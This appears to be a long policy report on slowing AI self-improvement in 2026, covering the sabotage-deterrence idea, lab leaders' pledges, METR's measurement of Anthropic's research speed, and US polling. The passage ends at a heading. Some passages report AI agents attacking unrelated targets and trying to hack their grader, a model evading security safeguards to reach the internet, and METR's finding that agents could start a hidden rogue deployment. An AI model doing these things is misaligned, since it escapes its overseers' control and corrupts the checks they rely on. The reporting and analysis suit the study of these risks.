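Labs may have more freedom than this dispute suggests. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes allow joint safety work. But the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, at the end of its term. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission were still asking for comments on possible new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

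Antitrust law mainly obstructs private agreements between labs. Each lab can still adopt a waiting period on its own and let outsiders report whether it complies. Rivals can read those reports without agreeing to anything. A law requiring every lab to wait equally long would provide firmer assurance, because no lab would have to rely on its competitors' goodwill.

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

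No legislature can bind both the United States and China. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive) doubt that a voluntary halt could work between them, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose that countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks to dominate the world through AI or risks losing control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

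A country would begin by spying on its rival's labs. It could then secretly sabotage a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be impractical, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and spies could still get inside.

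In the game between A and B, sabotage would reduce a lone racer's expected payoff. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe, and a racer whose project is wrecked gets 1 instead of 4. If the rival's sabotage succeeds with probability $s$, the racer's expected payoff is $4 - 3s$. Racing alone is worse than holding back once $s$ exceeds one-third, so the threat could deter a racer even if sabotage often failed, and even if the racer thought AI was perfectly safe.

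The threat of sabotage works only if a country can tell when its rival has started to race. Spies would have the same trouble as treaty inspectors in recognising a closed loop. If they missed one, the sabotage would come too late, and if they mistook ordinary work for one, one nuclear power might attack another for no reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would help to hide an attack on one. But a country that thinks a bug caused the failure will fix it and try again, without learning that its rival is willing to stop it. An open attack would make that willingness clearer but would be much more likely to provoke retaliation. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because a lab with copies of its code and models could resume on other computers.

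Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. Yet OpenAI has since announced a target date for an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic has told investors that it plans to close the loop on AI self-improvement. Companies that expected a foreign government to sabotage such projects would have good reason to keep quiet about them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm compliance without revealing secrets, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. These measures require much of the cooperation and checking that a negotiated limit would. The threat of sabotage might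 give a reluctant government a reason to accept inspections, but it could not replace them.

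## What have lab leaders said, and what have their labs done?

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a way to slow AI development if the need arose. By mid-September, the leaders of four rival labs said the need had arisen. OpenAI and Anthropic then each delayed a training run. Meanwhile, research at Anthropic, the lab whose research speed outsiders have studied most closely, was going about twice as fast as before.

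### Asking for the option to slow down

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the post that reported how much of the company's code Claude writes. They argued that the world should have the option of slowing or briefly halting work on the most capable models, so that alignment research and society could catch up. They did not ask anyone to use that option yet, and did not say that Anthropic would do so.

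Anthropic's post suggested a global mechanism for the leading labs to slow down together and show that they had done so. Anthropic loosely modelled this on arms control of intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of these missiles and inspected each other's sites. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Anthropic gave few details of how an AI version would work, but promised to discuss it with governments, researchers and rival companies over the next few months.

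Some researchers did not believe the company meant it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Giansiracusa also saw no chance of a slowdown, because he thought Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, would never agree to one.

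In July, employees of frontier AI companies made a more specific request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not ask the government to slow anyone down, and did not promise to slow down themselves.

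They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a newer American lab. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

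Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China, and seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in these complaints, and in the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The signatories had partly answered that objection by noting that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure explains why a lab might keep going, but it would not have prevented the labs from starting on the voluntary mechanisms Schulman wanted.

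### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that AI companies had to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He wrote that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

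Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so he thought studying them for signs of future danger would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are capable enough that researchers can learn a great deal from them about how alignment fails. The argument is reasonable, but it could always justify waiting longer, because next year's models will be more informative still.

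He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
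3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The commitment Anthropic made on its own would not slow the company down. Evaluators can confirm that a lab has kept a promise about speed, but in September Anthropic had not yet made one.

### The replies from rivals

According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Sam Altman's reply is the best documented. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman warned against losing control of powerful systems and concentrating them in a few hands. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, and he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. These measures would make a lab easier to check, but Altman could support all of them without accepting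 any particular pace of development.

Google's agreement was less surprising. Google researcher Stephanie Chan had written in her comment on the July statement that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported having the ability to slow down. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had signed the statement.

Karpf reports that Musk also responded favourably to the essay, but Musk's record is a reason not to assume that he will slow down. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the same year he launched xAI to build such models. Giansiracusa had predicted that Musk would never slow down.

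### OpenAI's warnings and its target date

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned about the dangers of advanced AI while leading the research that produces it. These dangers include engineered pathogens and models whose written reasoning people can no longer rely on. He also signed the July statement. According to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*, he and Altman wrote in a post that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that such a future would be dangerous and unfulfilling. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes a similar commitment, that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control".

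OpenAI nevertheless intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman announced that date in October 2025, and the company repeated it in September 2026, the same month he endorsed pacing. The goal and the endorsement are compatible if people supervise the automated researcher closely. But the July signatories specifically wanted tools to pace automated AI development, which OpenAI has set a deadline to achieve.

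In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical threshold, which it defines as a superhuman AI research scientist. An automated researcher that worked as well as OpenAI hopes might need only a small improvement to reach that threshold.

OpenAI has stopped work when something went wrong. Besides the two-week pause in July, it delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company lost research time in both cases. The delays are evidence that OpenAI will respond to a failure it has detected, which is easier to justify to investors than slowing down as a precaution.

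### How fast Anthropic was going

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, tested Amodei's claim about acceleration at his own company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers, employee surveys and the company's use of AI. Lorica notes that they also examined performance data for models Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

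The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other labs' models. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. After weighing all its evidence, METR settled on around 2 for well-defined tasks, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

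METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right and the effects of the different causes add together, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

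Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible for a company that wants the field to slow down, but a company protecting trade secrets would give it too. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

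In August, Anthropic publicly reported a speed-up of less than double but did not say how close to double it thought the speed-up was. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the company's private report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

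Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted the acceleration METR measured with what the company's leaders had been saying. The contrast is real, but most of that acceleration came before Amodei's essay, so a later assessment would better test whether he acted on what he wrote.

Labs kept releasing models quickly that autumn. Anthropic published safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and by mid-November it had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra over a similar period. In July, Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, had predicted that at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks.

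Launches are a poor measure of research speed because a new version may be a small update, and a lab's best internal models can improve while it releases nothing new. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when the data include unreleased models.

### Anthropic's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei moved from a general plan to five principles for legislation, and described what Anthropic would do voluntarily in the meantime. He again rejected a pause, but wrote that AI companies now had to "slow down enough to navigate" the most dangerous stretch of AI's development safely.

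| Principle | Anthropic's own conduct by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Publishes risk reports, with some material redacted |
| Testing and auditing | Let METR review the section on automated research in its August report |
| Embedded evaluators | Had begun working with them |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period; proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone |
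| Pacing the frontier | Moved the start of its next model's training from November to January |

The first three principles would give outsiders better information about what a lab was doing. Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercial models, and California's SB 53 already requires some of them. The other two principles would limit what a lab may do. Amodei wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human involvement, but might be able to "in the near future".

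Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". Amodei said the period might grow, and that even a short one would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommended for the industry. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, attributed the gap to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

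A company can ask for a longer wait than it adopts alone without contradicting itself, because a law would make its rivals wait too. But Anthropic has published no calculation that leads to 14 days, so it seems to have chosen the number based on what it was willing to lose. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 14-day wait would gain only about five weeks.

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, which may have been a greater sacrifice than its earlier decisions to put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and pause the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence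 that it used the time, although it is unclear from the count how many of the issues were serious.

These steps are unlikely to return Anthropic to its old pace. Suppose the delay had cost it six full weeks of progress in a year, which overstates the effect because its other research continued. A rate of 1.9 would have fallen to

$$1.9 \times \frac{46}{52} \approx 1.7$$

times the historical rate. Anthropic would still have made more than a year and a half of its former progress in twelve months.

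Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent, to $98.85, on the morning of the announcement. The company had listed its shares at $83 earlier in November, and the price had dipped below that in the week before the essay. One morning's trading can have many causes, but this rise does not suggest that a modest delay would ruin a company in Anthropic's position.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

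Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

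Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for shared standards. Evolving limits should govern how much smarter than people AI becomes, and labs should have to demonstrate that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each new level of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wanted a limit even on AI that shared human goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

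Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that someone must decide when an evolving limit moves. But he is too harsh on the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, which would put the burden of proof on the lab, as the strong form of precaution does. The proposal lacks a first threshold and a judge.

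Downes also notes that OpenAI pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word fragments in a text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual word or fragment at position $i$. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower it. Perplexity is attractive for a rule because evaluators can calculate it exactly on a fixed text. However, a lab can make a model much better at research through later stages of training or better tools without improving its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore leave much of what makes a model useful for automated AI research unrestricted.

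The limit in Altman and Brockman's statement applies to how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period applies to how labs use AI to build more AI. A lab could run a closed loop without exceeding OpenAI's limit, and people working without AI could in principle exceed it. The two proposals would work better together, but neither company has committed to the other's.

The question of who should be in control had become sensitive in the days before. Lotz mentions a report by her colleague Madison Mills that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Altman and Brockman may have chosen their title partly to set OpenAI apart from Anthropic.

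### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Meta's position is easier to find in its scientists' statements than in any company policy. Its AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for". Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, who leads work on alignment and risk, also signed. All the comments are personal and do not bind Meta.

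The company, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave METR access to its most capable internal models for a study of catastrophic risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. METR does not name xAI among the participants. The main evidence of xAI's position is therefore Musk's support for Amodei, which reflects his opinion more than his lab's conduct.

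Chinese scientists backed a ban on unsupervised self-improvement in Beijing in 2024, but no leading Chinese lab appears to have answered the American proposals with one of its own. Academics in China did follow the debate. A commentary from Fudan University described Anthropic's June post as an initiative to pause frontier development, subject to strict limitations. This overstates the post, since Favaro and Clark had asked only for the option to pause.

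American labs therefore have very little evidence about whether their Chinese rivals would hold back. Those rivals' silence could reflect a plan to race, private concern, or a decision to leave such questions to the government.

### Sincerity, regulation and publicity

People have explained the leaders' calls as sincere concern, as an attempt to shape regulation, and as publicity for technology that sounds more impressive when its makers fear it. One executive could have all three motives. Readers cannot infer the motives from the leaders' essays, because a worried executive and a cynical one might write the same thing. The labs' continued racing is not conclusive evidence either, since a lab that fears catastrophe may still race if it doubts that its rivals will stop.

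Actions that go against a company's interests are better evidence. Anthropic delayed a training run within weeks of going public, and it let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's research had accelerated. Amodei was also working on the risks of AI by 2016, well before he co-founded Anthropic, so his concern predates his commercial interest. The short waiting period, the heavy redactions and the company's plan, as Mowshowitz describes it, to close the loop point the other way. The record suggests that Amodei is sincerely worried but willing to give up only a limited amount while his rivals keep going.

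Amodei openly wants to shape regulation, which raises the question of whose interests his rules would serve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that his November proposals came shortly before the Democrats were due to take control of Congress, where some of the party's leaders wanted an AI bill. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would impose new costs mainly on other companies. Karpf argues that the leading AI company should not set the pace of development for everyone.

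Other parts of the proposal fit that suspicion less well. Anthropic was asking for regulation in 2023, when it was far from leading the race. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking a convenient rule would usually want Congress to override the states. A waiting period of up to 90 days, the limit given in Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), would also most burden a lab that often produces models at the frontier, as Anthropic does. If this is a bid to write the rules, it has not gone well so far; Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

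A clearer test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, such as a cap on research compute that became stricter for whichever lab was ahead. Anthropic's private lobbying would also be informative, particularly if the company asked legislators for exemptions that its leaders had not mentioned in public.

The argument that the June post was publicity rests largely on its timing. It appeared days after Anthropic confidentially applied to sell shares, and soon after investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained at the time that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Giansiracusa thought Anthropic's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful tool rather than a great leap.

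METR's assessment has since weakened the objection that these claims were just marketing. Outsiders with access to internal data found a large acceleration on well-defined tasks, so the claims had a factual basis, even if they were good for business. A desire for publicity also doesn't easily explain why lab leaders would alarm investors. Shares in companies that supply the industry fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, and Altman delayed OpenAI's listing over safety concerns.

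Anthropic could weaken the suspicion further by showing the redacted evidence to people who have no stake in its success. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, and the company could offer it first. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its safety and security work justifies resuming the postponed training run. Outsiders could judge that decision much better if the company published beforehand what it would count as enough progress.

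## What do opinion polls show about public support?

Most Americans agree with Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that AI companies had to slow down. In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). It is less clear whether they would support a limit on self-improvement, because pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general.

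### The autumn 2026 polls

Six days after Amodei's essay, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone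 could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The pollsters questioned 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling instead of relying on volunteers. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

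At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

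### How the question changes the answer

In polls taken on almost the same days, 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 64 percent of AP-NORC's thought AI was developing too fast. With samples of these sizes, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.5 points. The different questions probably explain much of the gap. AP-NORC asked people to describe the pace of development, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and mentioned safety in the option to stop. Someone could think the pace is about right and still want companies to wait for a safety evaluation.

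Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. Depending on the poll, 55 to 77 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another poll, described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), half of voters said so. Some pollsters ask about the use of AI, as Fox News did in a survey early in the year, and others ask about its development, as in the Economist/YouGov poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

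| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Fox News, early 2026 | How fast the use of AI is moving in the US | About 60% too quickly, 30% about right, 6% too slowly |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026, in Tech Newsday | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
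| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September 2026 | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. In Quinnipiac's poll a year later, the share who chose to stop was less than half as large. This is probably because Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down, rather than because the public had become so much less worried. Many people who would accept a pause when asked only about a pause seem to prefer the milder option.

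Nearly three-quarters of the people in the 2025 survey also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Many of them may have favored caution in general, without a view on which policy would be best.

Mentioning China sways respondents less than politicians might expect, at least when the alternative sounds sensible. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred developing AI carefully to manage the risks over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent of respondents put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent chose the reverse (International Business Times, 2026, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*).

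Yet 69 percent of the same respondents said it was important to stay ahead of China. At least half of them must have wanted both to put safety first and to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people would rank the two. Fox News did make voters choose, but they could choose a careful approach without accepting that China would overtake the United States. Support might fall if pollsters told voters that a long American pause might let China catch up.

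The polls also do little to show whether people would support safety standards despite their drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question included the phrase "even if it slows down AI development," but 77 percent of its respondents wanted development to slow down or stop anyway, so most of them would have seen that as a benefit. A better test would mention something people want and might have to wait for, such as a new treatment for a disease they fear.

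### What people want to slow down

None of the questions described above is about whether AI systems should do the research that produces their successors. People who want AI to slow down could be thinking of chatbots in schools, data centres near their homes, or AI taking their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries about self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A 60-day waiting period inside AI labs would do little to address that worry. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, wants to protect children and privacy, and a lab could satisfy her by changing its products without changing how it does research.

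A government could also respond to this unease by restricting new products, but that would not stop AI systems from improving themselves inside labs. Public support for slowing AI therefore doesn't determine whether limits should apply to release, to use inside the lab or to all development.

The answers about human control come closer to the purpose of a norm against the closed loop. But almost anyone can support human control, including the labs themselves, and people who share that goal can disagree about whether reaching it requires a person to approve every change to a model's training.

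Bryson Gillette's question is more specific, because it is about whether companies should build a particular kind of system. But it covers the result of AI research rather than how labs do the research.

Public fears also fit rules on release better than rules on self-improvement. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The second fear is closer to the main argument for restricting the closed loop, which is loss of control rather than misuse. Still, a third of Americans is a large share, given that few people had seen any evidence of this danger before that summer.

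Pollsters could ask about a particular stage of development. The AI Policy Institute asked about release in a June 2026 survey (AIPI 2026), with a question that described government experts testing the most advanced models for national security risks before companies released them. For internal deployment, pollsters might ask whether a company should have to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. They would need to explain why a company would want to use a model this way, and the explanation could influence the answers.

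### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The figure rose to 55 percent in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported, and was 53 percent in September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll trend tables (2026).

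Other surveys show attitudes toward AI becoming more negative. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

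Most of the change in Quinnipiac's results came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before lab leaders called for slower progress. The share expecting more harm than good from AI barely moved between March and September. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was also nearly the same in Pew's February survey and AP-NORC's September one. Public unease therefore began before the labs' warnings, which don't seem to have increased it much. Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, though, so it could miss a growing fear of losing control of AI.

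### Parties and votes

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The gap is smaller on safety. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of both parties considered human control highly important.

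These differences are fairly new. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56 percent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. If AI becomes a mainly partisan issue, each party could undo the other's limits when it wins power.

AI became an issue in the November midterm elections. Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were campaigning against its expansion. Much of the anger was about data centres, which voters blamed for rising electricity prices. In September, 72 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65 percent in March. A candidate could win those votes by blocking a data centre without having any policy on what its chips are used for.

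Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters say it is essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. People can call many issues important without voting on any of them, and this question combines regulation with job protection, which may matter more to most voters. Before the midterms, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the outcome. Better evidence would come from asking voters which issue decided their choice, or from testing whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over AI.

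Voters who want a limit also have no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. An earlier NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in late February and early March, also found distrust of both parties on AI, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Only 31 percent of adults in AP-NORC's poll approved of how President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, was handling AI. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 19 percent approved but 29 percent were unsure, so many voters may not have strong views on his policy.

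### From opinion to a norm

Elections can turn public opinion into law, but a norm can also develop without a law if labs expect to be punished for ignoring it. Their employees and customers are best placed to punish them.

Employees have some power because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and some have already used it by signing the July statement on pacing or turning down jobs over safety. Public opinion could add to this pressure if people became embarrassed to tell their friends they work on self-improving AI. But staff have chosen to work at these companies, and many believe it is better for careful people to build the technology than to leave it to others. Polls of the public can't show how many employees would refuse to work on a closed loop or resign over one.

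Customers have less influence. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it, so worry does not always stop people from using AI. Customers would also need an outside evaluator to tell them which companies kept to a limit, and a lab that broke the limit might still have the better product.

Distrust of AI companies may make people favour rules that outsiders enforce. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, 78 percent of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. People who think this may distrust a private agreement among labs to slow down, even if they want a slowdown. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people ranked the companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations,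 government regulators and independent scientific bodies.

A norm also requires people to expect others to disapprove if they break it. Someone may privately dislike AI systems that improve themselves but assume that most people don't care, and a lab may assume the same. Publishing polls can correct this assumption, but a company would learn more from a question about whether people would stop using its products, or think less of its staff, if it broke a limit.

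These surveys covered only Americans, so they can't show whether people in China, Britain or the European Union would support the same limits. In China, public opinion would also have to influence policy without competitive national elections. Americans disagree about whether to seek common rules. In a survey of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

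## What have hearings and bills asked for?

In June 2026, a witness told the Senate banking committee that America had to win the AI race with China. By the end of September, another witness had asked senators to slow the race. That autumn, legislators in Congress and California drafted several bills to limit AI self-improvement or let a regulator limit it, but none had become law by 9 December.

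### Testimony in the Senate and in New York

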